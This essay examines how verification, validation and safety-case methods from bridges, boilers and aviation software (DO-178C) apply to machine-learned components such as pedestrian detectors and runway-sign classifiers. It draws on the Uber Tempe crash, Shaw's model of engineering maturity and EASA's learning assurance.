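# Verification, validation and safety cases in machine learning engineering

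## Basic ideas, and how a trained model differs from a designed part

Engineers use verification, validation and safety cases (written arguments that a system is safe enough for its use) to decide whether a machine that could hurt people is fit for service. Aviation, nuclear power and civil engineering rely on such methods, which their engineers developed for parts that somebody had designed and could explain. In machine learning, a computer instead adjusts a program until its outputs fit a set of examples. This raises the questions of which older methods also work for machine learning, and whether the field is going through the stages that took bridge and boiler building from craft to mature engineering.

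### The terms, applied to a brake

Automatic braking for pedestrians is a convenient example because engineers can build it with or without machine learning, and the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, has specified what it should do. NHTSA's 2024 rule, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, requires it on new cars and light trucks, and most manufacturers must comply by September 2029.

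A specification is a statement of required behaviour precise enough to check a system against. "Don't hit people" is too vague to qualify. NHTSA's 2023 proposal comes closer. Above 10 km/h, the car would have to brake on its own when a collision with a pedestrian was imminent, and in set track tests, by day and in the dark, it could not touch a mannequin. The final rule requires automatic braking for a detected pedestrian at speeds up to 45 mph, according to Fleet Equipment's *NHTSA finalizes AEB rule for light-duty trucks; heavy-duty rule being finalized*. American law requires vehicle standards to be stated in objective terms, and "pedestrian" is hard to define objectively for a machine. Using a mannequin avoids this problem because regulators can fix its size, posture, appearance and radar reflection.

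Verification is checking that a system meets its written specification. NASA's *Distinctions between Product Verification and Product Validation* describes it as proof, by test, analysis, inspection or demonstration, that the product meets each "shall" statement. For the brake, that means driving at the mannequin. Validation is checking that the system and its specification serve the real need in real use. It can use the same four methods, but its evidence has to come from realistic conditions, such as the insurance-industry estimate, cited by NHTSA, that pedestrian braking reduces pedestrian crashes by 25 to 27 percent. GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* repeats the software engineer Barry Boehm's 1984 version of the distinction, in which validation is the question "am I building the right product?" and verification is the question "am I building the product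 right?"

Both kinds of check need stated operating conditions, which are the range of situations in which the makers intend a system to work. Vehicle engineers call this range the "operational design domain". For a brake, it might cover speeds, types of road, weather and light.

A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to harm in some conditions. SEBoK's *System Safety* quotes the US military's definition, which also counts damage to property and the environment as harm. A car closing on a person whom its automatic braking system has not detected is a hazard, though the driver often reacts in time to prevent harm. Braking hard for no reason is also a hazard if a lorry is close behind. A car that brakes on weak evidence will hit fewer people but cause more rear-end collisions. Engineers weigh these harms against each other using risk, which combines the likelihood of a harm with its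 severity.

Assurance means both justified confidence that a system has a stated property and the work that produces that confidence. The international vocabulary for it, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), does not cover how to measure or demonstrate any particular property, so engineers in each field have to work that out themselves.

### Passing the test and failing on the road

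Suppose the engineers specify only daylight tests for their brake. The car stops for the mannequin every time, so verification succeeds. It then goes on sale in the United States, where 77 percent of pedestrian deaths happen in the dark, according to NHTSA. The specification omitted the case that mattered most, and further checking against the same specification would never reveal the omission.

Real specifications have had gaps like this. In 2016, twenty carmakers promised to make low-speed automatic braking standard, and about 90 percent of new light vehicles built in 2022 had automatic braking. But NHTSA found that the vast majority of deaths and injuries occur above 25 mph, faster than the promise covered. NHTSA also made an error in its own test scenario for an obstructed pedestrian, which it corrected later in 2024 in a second document with the same title as its rule (NHTSA, 2024).

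In March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a test car controlled by Uber's experimental driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night. An omission in the system's design contributed to her death. The car was within its operating conditions. It was on a mapped route and a dry road, at about the permitted 45 mph, and Uber had not restricted night driving. According to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the federal accident investigation, radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The system classified her variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian, because its design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded her tracking history, so it kept predicting that she would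 stand still or travel along the next lane. It predicted that she would be in the car's path only 1.2 seconds before impact, and then, as designed, delayed braking for one second to guard against false alarms. The system reported no sensor or system failure on the trip.

Other factors complicate this case. The system was still in development, a human operator sat behind the wheel to catch its mistakes, and the NTSB named her distraction by her phone as the probable cause. Still, the software did what its designers had built it to do, and the omission remained after Uber's test fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times.

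None of this is unique to machine learning, or even to software. Leveson (2003), in *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering*, retells an Air Force account of a missile silo whose designers had sized the elevator's counterweights only for raising a fuelled missile. Nobody had considered that a crew might need to lower one, and the first attempt to do so destroyed the silo. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, attribute all failures of modern aircraft to poor validation of requirements and no accidents to poor verification. They cite the Boeing 737 crashes in which the makers had not dealt with the hazard of a single faulty sensor. Their claim is sweeping, and it concerns an industry that verifies slowly and at great expense, so it does not show that verification would be the easy part elsewhere.

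### Reliability without safety, and the reverse

Reliability is the probability that a part meets its specification over a given period and under given conditions. A braking system that ignores everyone outside a crosswalk, as its specification allows, can be perfectly reliable and still kill people. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes a real case, the Mars Polar Lander. The spacecraft's legs produced a spurious signal when they unfolded during descent. The software interpreted the signal as touchdown, which is what its engineers had been told it would mean, and shut the engines down too early. The lander crashed even though the legs and the software had both worked correctly.

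If a car's brake fails its self-test every other morning and the car then cannot be driven, the brake is unreliable, but nobody gets hurt on those mornings. Dulac and colleagues describe a similar case in human operators who break a prescribed procedure to prevent an accident. These operators are unreliable when measured against the procedure, but they keep the plant safe. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, by contrast, operators followed their training and an accident resulted.

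Leveson concludes that safety is a property of the whole system, including its people and surroundings, and not of any single component. For machine learning, this means that a detector's accuracy, however high, measures the detector's reliability and not the safety of the car, which also depends on how the brake responds to the detector's mistakes.

### How engineers train a neural network

Suppose the engineers build the brake's pedestrian detector as a neural network, a program made of many layers of simple calculations. Each calculation multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds the results, applies a simple fixed function and passes the answer to the next layer. The first layer takes in pixel values, and the last produces a score for "pedestrian present". Training then runs as follows.

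1. People collect images from car cameras and label each one as containing a pedestrian or not.
2. The computer sets the weights at random, so that the first scores are worthless.
3. It runs a batch of images through the network and compares the scores with the labels. The result is a single number, the loss, which is large when the scores are badly wrong.
4. For every weight it calculates the slope of the loss, meaning how much the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly, and moves the weight a little way in the opposite direction. In symbols, the new weight is w − η × ∂L/∂w, where L is the loss and η a small step size.
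5. It repeats this over many batches until the loss stops improving. The engineers then measure accuracy on labelled images that they kept out of training.

The engineers choose the images, how to arrange the sums and how to measure error, but not the weights, of which there may be millions.

### Four differences from a designed part

**Data replace part of the specification.** Engineers can still require the car to stop for pedestrians, but nobody can write out which arrangements of pixels the detector should count as a pedestrian. The labelled images therefore stand in for the definition, much as the mannequin does in the federal rule. A careful reader might notice a missing clause in a document, but a missing kind of image is harder to spot among a million others. Testing on held-out images may not reveal the gap either, because they usually come from the same collection. If hardly anyone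 in that collection is pushing a bicycle, the measured accuracy can be excellent even though the detector fails on people who are.

**No part of a trained network corresponds to a requirement.** After the Tempe crash, investigators could identify the rule that discarded tracking history, and Uber changed it. A trained network has no such rule, because its response to people with bicycles depends on many weights that also affect everything else it does. This undermines verification. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that showing an implementation meets its specification depends largely on understanding how it works in every circumstance, and engineers seldom have that understanding of learned behaviour.

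**Small changes in the input can change the output.** If a steel bracket holds 1,000 kilograms, an engineer can safely assume that it holds 990, so a few tests cover a wide range. Engineers can't make the same assumption about a neural network. A weighted sum of a million inputs, where every weight is either +0.001 or −0.001, shows why. If each input moves up or down by 0.01 at random, the effects mostly cancel, and the total typically changes by about 0.01. If each input instead moves up by 0.01 where its weight is positive and down by 0.01 where its weight is negative, the total rises by 10, which is a thousand times as much. Many real networks behave roughly like such a sum when the input changes are small. Random tests can therefore miss a change that a deliberate search would find.

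Ordinary software can also respond very differently to nearly identical inputs. Uber's system would brake hard if its maximum permitted braking could prevent a collision, and would only slow the car gradually if it could not, so a tiny difference in distance could determine which it did. But a programmer had specified that threshold, so a tester could choose cases close to it, whereas nobody knows beforehand where a neural network's response will change abruptly.

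**Retraining can alter all of a model's behaviour at once.** If engineers add several thousand images of people with bicycles and train a detector again, every weight in the network may change, and the new detector could be slightly worse at recognising children. Replacing a car's brake pad, by contrast, leaves its headlights as they were. The damage from retraining is often small, and running the old tests again will catch some of it. But the engineers cannot check only the behaviour they meant to change, because the old results came from a different program.

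### Learned components and general-purpose models

The pedestrian detector is a learned component, which is a part of a larger system that is built for one task and gets its behaviour from training on data. Its engineers know where it will operate and what happens if it errs, so they can list hazards and add other parts to compensate. One such part is a guard, a separate checker that watches the system as it runs and that engineers can assure strongly. The Tempe car had a second brake, fitted by Volvo, but it was inactive whenever Uber's system drove. In a later simulation, Volvo's brake avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo ran the simulation itself and assumed ideal sensors, so the figures probably overstate the brake's performance, but they show how much a second safeguard might have helped.

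A general-purpose model is a model trained for open-ended tasks, such as the large language models that answer questions and write software. People in the field call the most capable ones frontier models. Nobody can list all the uses of such a model in advance, because its users keep finding new ones. Bloomfield and Rushby examine how this affects ordinary safety engineering, which they divide into eight steps: describe the environment, state what the system must do, look for hazards, set safety requirements, validate those requirements, specify how the system will work, verify it, and argue the whole case. Machine learning of any kind makes specifying and verifying difficult. A general-purpose model also makes the first five steps difficult, because its developer does not know the environment. The final step, the argument, depends on the other seven.

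They answer that application builders must do the early steps, and that the model's developer should ask which general claims about the model would help those builders most. There is a precedent in aviation, where the US regulator certifies aeroplanes, engines and propellers, but never software by itself.

A general-purpose model can also be used for a narrow job, and Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that companies may now do this instead of using custom-built parts. A carmaker that used such a model in its brakes would know the operating environment and could list the hazards. But the weights would be no easier to interpret, and if the supplier retrained the model to suit other customers, the carmaker would have to gather its evidence again.

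## How bridges and boilers moved from craft to engineering

Early bridge and boiler builders could not fully explain how their products worked either. Roman masons had no way to calculate the forces in an arch, and many operators of the first steamboats held false theories about why boilers burst. Later engineers learned to predict arch forces and boiler failures before building.

In *Prospects for an engineering discipline of software*, the computer scientist Mary Shaw (1990) looked to these older fields to judge what software might become. She concluded that software engineering was not yet a true engineering discipline but could be one. Her model of how a field becomes an engineering discipline draws on James Kip Finch, a civil engineer whose history *Engineering and Western Civilization* appeared in 1951.

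### Shaw's three stages

Gibbs (1994), in *Software's Chronic Crisis*, sets out Shaw's stages roughly as follows.

| | Craft | Commercial practice | Professional engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who practises | Virtuosos and gifted amateurs | Skilled craftsmen | Educated professionals |
| How they work | Intuition and brute force, with little thought for materials | Established procedure, with an eye on cost | Analysis and theory |
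| How knowledge progresses | Haphazardly | By practical refinement | Through science |
| How others learn it | Slowly and casually | Training in the mechanics of the job | Formal education and handbooks |
| What they make it for | Their own use | Sale | New applications and many kinds of buyer |

A field can be in several stages at once. In 1994, programmers still wrote most personal computer software by hand. Most business and government systems used some production controls, and a few safety-critical systems used rigorous methods.

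Growing demand moves a field out of craft. People who make things for sale need to repeat a result at a predictable cost, so they set procedures and train workers to follow them. Eventually they meet problems that the procedures cannot solve, which prompts research. In chemical manufacturing, for example, alkali works were large enough by the 1850s to pollute the British Midlands, but each kind of plant was still a separate trade. In 1887 George Davis identified the operations that different plants had in common, and in 1915 Arthur D. Little refined the idea into "unit operations". Distilling and filtering follow the same principles whatever the product, so a student who learns them once can help to design a plant for a new chemical.

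Somebody also has to codify the research, putting it in a form that people can use without repeating it. Shaw points out that handbooks let novices handle routine designs and free the most talented people for harder ones. Shaw's later slides, *Progress toward an Engineering Discipline of Software*, describe engineering as what "enables ordinary people to do things that formerly required virtuosos". Codification takes time, and the slides cite a 1985 estimate by Samuel Redwine and William Riddle that a software idea takes 15 to 20 years to get from basic research to general use.

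### Bridges

Shaw's own example is the bridge. InfoQ's *Software*, a report of a talk she gave in 2015, says that Roman builders repaired what had failed and applied the lesson to the next bridge. They did not use mathematics to set sizes, yet their construction methods lasted until the nineteenth century. Later builders added rules of proportion, including a fifteenth-century one that set one dimension of a bridge at a quarter of its height. Such a rule preserves experience well, but only about bridges similar to the ones it came from, and builders cannot tell from the rule whether it still applies when the material or the span changes.

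Theory does better because it relates the load to the stress, which is force per unit of area. Take a rectangular beam of breadth b and depth d, supported at both ends across a gap of length L, with a load P at its middle. The greatest stress in it is

σ = 3PL / 2bd²

Doubling a beam's breadth halves the stress in it, but doubling its depth cuts the stress to a quarter. With the formula for this stress and a table of how much stress each material can bear, an engineer can reject a beam that is too weak before it is built.

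Structural analysis took a long time to develop. Shaw says that the hardest part was finding the right concepts, such as force, and that the work also needed calculus. Isaac Newton and Pierre Varignon explained how forces combine in the late seventeenth century. Charles-Augustin de Coulomb analysed bending in 1773, and Claude-Louis Navier turned it into a usable theory in the 1820s, much later than Shaw's slides suggest. The iron bridge at Coalbrookdale went up in 1779, after Coulomb's analysis but before Navier's theory. Shaw dates the formal analysis of a whole bridge to about 1850 and a worked-out body of structural analysis to about 1900. Pennsylvania's transport department now requires designers of simple bridges to use its software, which turns a statement of the problem into finished drawings for spans of 18 to 200 feet.

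### Three collapses

Bridges still failed as the theory improved. In May 1847 a girder in Robert Stephenson's new railway bridge over the River Dee, at Chester, broke under a train, and five people died. Stephenson had used cast iron, which is strong when squeezed but weak when stretched, and had added wrought-iron bars to help it resist stretching. Engineers had used such girders successfully on shorter spans. The government responded by appointing a royal commission on the use of iron in railway structures.

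In August 1907 the half-built Quebec Bridge fell into the St Lawrence River and killed 75 workers. Its engineers had lengthened the main span from 1,600 to 1,800 feet, a world record, without properly recalculating the bridge's own weight, and compression members buckled. Another royal commission blamed the engineers' judgement. It also found that the profession did not know enough about how large steel columns behave, although by Shaw's dates structural analysis was already complete.

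The Tacoma Narrows Bridge, in Washington State, opened in July 1940 and fell that November in a wind of about 40 miles per hour. Its designers had allowed for a much stronger wind pushing steadily from the side, and the best theory of the day seemed to justify a very slender deck, with girders 8 feet deep on a span of 2,800 feet. But the deck began to twist, drawing more energy from the wind with every cycle. The designers' calculations had not accounted for this motion. Engineers have since tested models of long suspension bridges in wind tunnels.

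Henry Petroski, an engineer who wrote about failure, argued in *Design Paradigms* (1994) that success leads to such collapses. The first people to design a new type of bridge are cautious because they know they don't fully understand it. When their bridges stand, later designers make them longer and lighter, and gradually forget which assumptions made the early ones safe. Simple mechanics supports his argument. In a beam that carries only its own weight, the greatest stress is proportional to L²/d, where L is the beam's length and d is its depth. Doubling every dimension of a successful beam therefore doubles the stress, and at some size an effect that designers had neglected becomes critical.

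Petroski also took up an observation by Paul Sibly and Alastair Walker that major bridge failures had come about thirty years apart, roughly one professional generation. This claim is weaker because it depends on a few dates picked from a long record of collapses, and choosing different disasters would break the pattern. But the mechanism doesn't depend on the interval. The mechanism also complicates Shaw's model, because some of the things that analysis lets engineers build, and that no craftsman would have dared to attempt, collapse.

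### Boilers

The stress in the wall of a cylindrical boiler is pD/2t, where p is the steam pressure, D the diameter and t the plate thickness. Eighteenth-century boilers rarely worked above 10 pounds per square inch and seldom exploded. In the early nineteenth century, Richard Trevithick and others began to use more than 30, which would triple the stress in an otherwise identical boiler. Britain recorded 2 explosions in the first decade of that century, 104 in the 1840s and 483 in the 1860s. Those in the 1860s killed 710 people. More boilers and better records explain part of the rise, but Bartrip's *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* finds that from about 1840 deaths grew faster than steam power did. Some users put bricks on the safety valve to raise the pressure. One factory inspector knew of a 12-year-old in sole charge of boilers beneath four storeys of workers.

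Leveson (1994), in *High-pressure steam engines and computer software*, compares the spread of these engines with the introduction of computers to control dangerous machines. She thought software had caused few accidents so far because engineers had been cautious about where they used it, but that its economic benefits were eroding this caution. Steam users had likewise been tempted to adopt a profitable machine before anyone understood how it failed.

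American steamboats are the clearest example of understanding catching up with practice. In 1830 the US Treasury agreed to pay the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts, to find out why boilers exploded. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* describes the experiments. The investigators built a small glass boiler with brass ends, and blew up others in an abandoned quarry. They found that a gradual rise in pressure was just as deadly as a sudden one, although steamboat men believed that only a sudden rise could burst a boiler. They also found that adding water to an overheated boiler lowered the pressure, contrary to a respected engineer's claim that the water flashed into steam and burst the boiler.

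The Institute reported on explosions in 1836, but hardly anyone on the rivers noticed, and most practitioners worked without its findings for the next thirteen years. Apart from the version in the Institute's own journal, only 500 copies of the report existed. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, date wider understanding from 1849, when the Commissioner of Patents issued 10,000 copies of a report that included long extracts from the Institute's.

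### Inspectors and insurers

Congress acted only after the steamboat *Moselle* blew up near Cincinnati in April 1838, killing 151 people by one count and more than 180 by another. The resulting Act required boiler inspections twice a year, but gave inspectors no criteria to apply, and their only pay was a $5 fee from the boat's owner. Many inspections were perfunctory or fraudulent. In 1852 Congress set up a federal inspection service that could order changes and license engineers. It also required a safety valve in a locked case and had inspectors test each boiler every year with water at one and a half times its working pressure. Water barely compresses, so a weak boiler tends to leak or split in such a test instead of exploding.

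Langlois and colleagues estimated how far passengers and crews travelled on the western rivers, and used this to calculate explosions per million person-miles. The yearly rate averaged 0.044 for 1825 to 1829, 0.0087 for 1845 to 1852 and 0.0023 for 1853 to 1860, so it fell about fivefold before the Act of 1852 and almost fourfold after it. They found no measurable effect from the Act of 1838. They then projected the pre-1852 trend forward, as if Congress had not passed the second Act. The projected rate is more than four times the actual rate in 1853 but less than twice the actual rate in 1860, which suggests that the law mostly hastened an improvement already under way.

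Their paper is a first draft, and it cannot fully separate the law's effect from that of machinery that came into use at about the same time. Most explosions happened at or near docks. The pump that fed water to the boilers ran off the boat's drive shaft, so it stopped when the boat did. The water level then fell while the fire kept burning, and the exposed metal weakened. Shortly before 1852, steamboats widely adopted the "doctor pump", which kept working at the dock.

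Britain relied more on private inspection. According to Grace's Guide, boiler explosions led the engineer William Fairbairn to study the mechanics of boilers. In 1855 he founded an inspection association in Manchester, partly to remove any excuse for government inspection. But the association lost nothing if a boiler it had inspected blew up, and from 1859 insurers competed with it by offering both inspection and compensation. By 1864 the association had to accept liability too. Insurance did not always help, because many owners bought only about £100 of cover to get cheap inspections, and some insurers had so little at stake that they didn't inspect. In 1871 a parliamentary committee, whose chairman was also on the committee of Fairbairn's association, rejected compulsory inspection, partly for fear that owners would stop feeling responsible. An Act of 1882 provided for official inquiries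 into explosions, but the state did not go on to inspect land boilers regularly.

The rules for building boilers took even longer. In 1905 an explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people, and in 1907 the state set up a board to write boiler rules. Other states began to write different rules, which caused problems for manufacturers that sold to several states. In 1915 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) issued a common code, which many states and cities then made law. Such a code reflects lessons from earlier failures. For example, according to Farm Collector, a magazine for owners of old machinery, it bars boilers with overlapping seams from high-pressure service after 20 years because cracks in those seams grow slowly.

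### How well the model holds up

Shaw's table credits science with progress in professional engineering, but in both histories practice often came before theory. Roman bridges built without theory stood for centuries. Langlois and colleagues quote the historian Louis Hunter, who attributed the improvement of steamboat engines to countless small adjustments by anonymous craftsmen and foremen. They knew that low water went with explosions long before they knew why. Shaw accepts much of this. Her slides first define engineering as applying "scientific" knowledge, then replace that word with "codified", and she says that science often grows out of codifying what practitioners already do. This is a good reply, because experience alone could not tell anyone whether a bridge unlike all earlier ones would stand. But it also makes the model vaguer, because if well-organised experience is enough, commercial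 practice differs from engineering only in degree.

Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer who turned to history, went further in *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (1990). He argued that engineers produce their own knowledge and do not only apply science. From 1916 to 1926 William Durand and Everett Lesley tested model propellers in a wind tunnel at Stanford, changing the shape a little each time, because no theory predicted performance well enough for designers to rely on. Vincenti also describes how American engineers and test pilots spent about 25 years turning pilots' opinions about how well an aeroplane handled into a specification with measurable requirements, such as how hard the pilot must pull the stick to produce a given acceleration. Both efforts produced knowledge that ordinary designers could look up, as Shaw's model requires. But they are evidence against her table,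 where progress in the professional stage depends on science.

The table omits public anger and law, though the *Moselle* and Brockton factory explosions clearly helped bring about change. Shaw's best defence for omitting them is the contrast between the two steamboat Acts. The first set no technical criteria, and only the second, which required a pressure test and an adequate water supply, had a measurable effect. But the second Act also changed who paid the inspectors and what they could order, so the technical criteria may not explain the whole difference. Knowledge also did little without enforcement, judging by the Franklin Institute's neglected report. A field therefore seems to need enforcement as well as codified knowledge.

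The hardest objection to answer is that Shaw took her pattern from fields that succeeded. Gibbs's version of her history of chemistry begins with alchemists, who discovered alcohol but whose main project, making gold, never became a branch of engineering. Software is a fairer test, because Shaw applied the model to it before anyone knew the outcome. In 1994 Gibbs thought that software development might reach the level of an industrial-age engineering discipline within the decade. According to InfoQ, Shaw said in 2015 that it still had not. This doesn't refute her, since bridges took far longer, but a model that allows for any delay predicts very little. The model works better as a diagnosis, because one can use it to ask which features of bridge and boiler engineering other fields already have, whether or not they must pass through the same stages.

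### Marks of a mature field

An outsider could look for the following signs that any field has moved from craft to engineering. The first four are Shaw's, and the others come from the history of bridges and boilers.

1. Designers make deliberate trade-offs within limits of time, money and knowledge, and can explain what they gave up.
2. They base decisions on the best codified knowledge available, preferably scientific, and not on one expert's intuition.
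3. Handbooks, standards or tools allow a competent newcomer to do routine work, as Pennsylvania's software does for short bridges.
4. Analysis of a design predicts how the finished product will behave, and tests of the product usually confirm the prediction.
5. Practitioners state the range within which their methods hold, and gather new evidence before they go beyond it.
6. Independent people investigate failures, including those that kill nobody, and publish the causes. The field then changes its rules.
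7. Those rules contain criteria that an inspector can check, and somebody has the power to take a failing product out of use.
8. People who design or operate dangerous products have to prove their competence first.
9. The field measures failures against use, as in explosions per person-mile, and the rate falls over time.

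## How aviation checks software, and what breaks when the software is learned

Aviation has most of these marks, for software as well as for wings and engines. Developers of airliner software normally follow DO-178C, a standard that the American body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE issued jointly in 2011. It lists the evidence that developers must show a regulator before the aircraft can enter service. Much of this evidence depends on a person having written the program.

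### From a hazard to an assurance level

One part of an autopilot holds an airliner at a chosen altitude. Engineers begin by working out how it could fail and what each failure would do to the aircraft. If it switches itself off and sounds a warning, the pilots take over and little harm follows, but if it pushes the nose down hard just after take-off, it could kill everyone on board. The engineers put each failure in one of five categories by severity. The category determines how rare the failure must be and how rigorously developers must work on software that could cause it.

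| Category | Typical effect | Most often it may happen, per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | A |
| Hazardous | A few deaths or serious injuries, or a crew close to its limits | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly some injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000, as a guide | D |
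| No safety effect | None | No limit | E |

These figures are for large airliners. Regulators derived the strictest one from the accident record. Older airliners had suffered about one serious accident per million flight hours, and aircraft systems had caused roughly a tenth of those, or one per ten million hours. Regulators then assumed that an airliner might have a hundred separate failures capable of destroying it and divided that rate equally among them, which limits each failure to one per billion flight hours. A thousand aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years accumulate 90 million hours, so at that limit a given failure has about a 9 percent chance of ever happening in the fleet. Regulators also require that no single fault cause a catastrophic failure, however unlikely that fault is.

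Altitude-hold software that could command a fatal dive is Level A unless another part of the aircraft can reliably stop the dive.

### Requirements, code and tests

DO-178C has 71 objectives for Level A software, 62 for Level C and 26 for Level D. Developers of an autopilot, for example, first write high-level requirements, such as "when the autopilot is engaged and the aircraft is more than 50 feet above the selected altitude, lower the nose". They then write low-level requirements, which give the calculation in enough detail for a programmer to turn it straight into code. They also record which lines of code implement each requirement and which tests check it. Reviewers follow these links in both directions to find requirements that nobody implemented and lines of code that no requirement calls for, which might do something unwanted in flight.

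Testers write tests from the requirements and then measure how much of the code the tests ran. If some code never ran, the tests or the requirements are incomplete, or the code does something nobody intended. At Level C, the tests must run every statement. At Level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires the tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

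The requirement above gives a decision with two conditions: if the autopilot is engaged AND the aircraft is too high, lower the nose. Suppose the programmer typed OR by mistake.

| Test | Engaged? | Too high? | Correct result (AND) | Result with the mistake (OR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Lower the nose | Lower the nose |
| 2 | Yes | No | Do nothing | Lower the nose |
| 3 | No | Yes | Do nothing | Lower the nose |
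| 4 | No | No | Do nothing | Do nothing |

Test 1 alone runs every statement. Tests 1 and 4 make the decision come out both true and false, which is enough for Level B, and the faulty program passes both tests. MC/DC needs tests 1, 2 and 3. Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the aircraft's height, tests 1 and 3 differ only in whether the autopilot is engaged, and each pair should give two different results. The faulty program fails tests 2 and 3. For a decision with ten independent conditions, MC/DC usually needs about 11 tests, while trying every combination would take 1,024.

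### Why the standard assures a process

None of these objectives measures how often the software fails, and DO-178C warns engineers not to treat a software level as a failure rate. Manufacturers can estimate how quickly a metal part will wear out from data on similar parts, but a software fault is in every copy from the first day and causes a failure whenever the inputs that trigger it occur. Nobody could fly enough test hours to observe a failure rate of one in a billion. Regulators instead look for evidence that the developers worked in a way that leaves few mistakes.

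The best argument for this approach is its record. Bloomfield and Rushby hold that no modern aircraft has crashed because of poor verification. They point out that the methods are quite elementary, mostly code reviews, automated analysis and testing, with very little mathematical proof. They also separate a safety claim from the confidence people have in it. A developer might claim fewer than one failure per billion hours and be 95 percent confident of that claim, with the confidence figure coming from expert judgement.

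But the record is for the whole process, applied to code that people wrote. We can't tell from it which of the 71 objectives prevented accidents, or whether they would prevent any when the software is learned.

### The same objectives for a neural network

Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, went through the objectives for a network trained before flight and never retrained during it. In their scheme, engineers still write the high-level requirements in words, but the trained network replaces the low-level requirements. Programmers then write code that carries out the network's calculations.

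| Objective | For a neural network | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Planning, version control and quality assurance | Holds | The work is the same, though the data sets are large |
| Written high-level requirements that match the system's requirements | Holds | People write them before training |
| Testing the finished program against those requirements | Holds | Testers can compare outputs with requirements as usual |
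| Checking that the program suits the aircraft's computer | Holds | Testers run it on that computer |
| Tracing the low-level design to requirements | Fails | Nobody can say which weights carry out which requirement |
| Reviewing the low-level design for accuracy and consistency | Fails as a human review | Tests on data can replace it only in part |
| Showing that tests cover the low-level design | Fails | Nobody can read the design to see what the tests missed |
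| Running all of the code in tests | Becomes trivial | Almost any input runs all of it |

The code for a neural network is a short loop that repeats the same arithmetic for every layer, and every image goes through the same lines. A 2017 paper on the testing tool DeepXplore, cited by Dmitriev and colleagues, reported that one randomly chosen input ran 100 percent of a network's code. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) adds little because the loop contains hardly any decisions. If the engineers replaced all the trained weights with random numbers, the network would be useless, but the same tests would still achieve full coverage.

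Researchers have therefore proposed other measures, such as the share of a network's neurons (its individual units) that the tests activate. This measure at least depends on the weights. But a network of only 100 neurons has 2¹⁰⁰ possible combinations of active and inactive neurons, and a few tests might activate each neuron once while trying almost none of those combinations. Dmitriev and colleagues say new methods of this kind are often still at an early stage.

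Developers also cannot avoid the problem by treating the weights as settings. DO-178C lets them keep configuration tables in a file separate from the code, and weights resemble such a table. But developers would then have to verify all the behaviour that results from the file's contents, which is practical for a few dozen settings but not for a large network.

Dmitriev and colleagues conclude that a network could meet every objective at Level D under the existing rules. They are right, but only because Level D, which covers software whose failure would do little harm, has few requirements and excludes the objectives that a network fails.

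### Two networks that check each other

In a later study, *Runway Sign Classifier*, Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023) tried to reach Level C with a program they built to read airport signs through a camera on the aircraft. The program's level depends on how the aircraft uses its output. It is Level D if it only displays signs to the pilots, and Level B or A if it guides an aircraft that taxis by itself. The researchers chose a Level C use, in which the program warns the pilots or applies the brakes when the aircraft is about to pass a holding sign without permission.

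The researchers ran two networks side by side and assigned each to Level D. One has 19 layers and the other 50, different people built them in different programming languages, and each learned from images made with a different flight simulator. A conventional program, the monitor, compares their outputs and blocks them if the networks name different signs or draw boxes around the sign that overlap too little. The monitor divides the area inside both boxes by the total area the two boxes cover, and requires a result of at least 0.32. Two boxes of equal size pass if they share just under half their area. The researchers chose this threshold for convenience rather than safety, so that the system would be available more than 95 percent of the time.

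Using two different designs is an established technique in aviation, and it probably helps here. But Bloomfield and Rushby warn that engineers can't assume such designs fail independently, and that it is very hard to estimate how much a second one adds. Both networks learned from simulated images, so something that no simulator draws properly, such as dirt on a sign, might mislead both. The monitor is also better at stopping a wrong reading than a missing one, since the pilots get no warning when it blocks an output.

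### Learning assurance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is developing an approach called learning assurance. Its main idea is that if engineers can't trace a requirement to a model's weights, they can at least trace it to the data that produced them. Learning assurance aims to show that developers have found and corrected the errors in the data and the training, and that the model works on new inputs. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) argues that the behaviour of such a model is inseparable from its data and its training.

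Engineers often draw ordinary development as a V. They write ever more detailed requirements on the way down, build the product at the bottom, and test it against each level of requirements on the way up. EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops neural networks for aircraft, stretched the V into a W, with a second descent and ascent:

1. Engineers write requirements for the learned part, including its operating conditions.
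2. They collect and label data, check the data against those conditions, and keep the images for training, tuning and testing apart.
3. They choose a type of network and train it.
4. They test the trained model on data that it has not seen. This is the middle peak of the W.
5. They turn the model into a program for the aircraft's computer, which may mean rounding the weights or removing some.
6. They test the converted program on that computer, because conversion can change its behaviour.
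7. They check the data and the training again, independently, and test the learned part against the original requirements.

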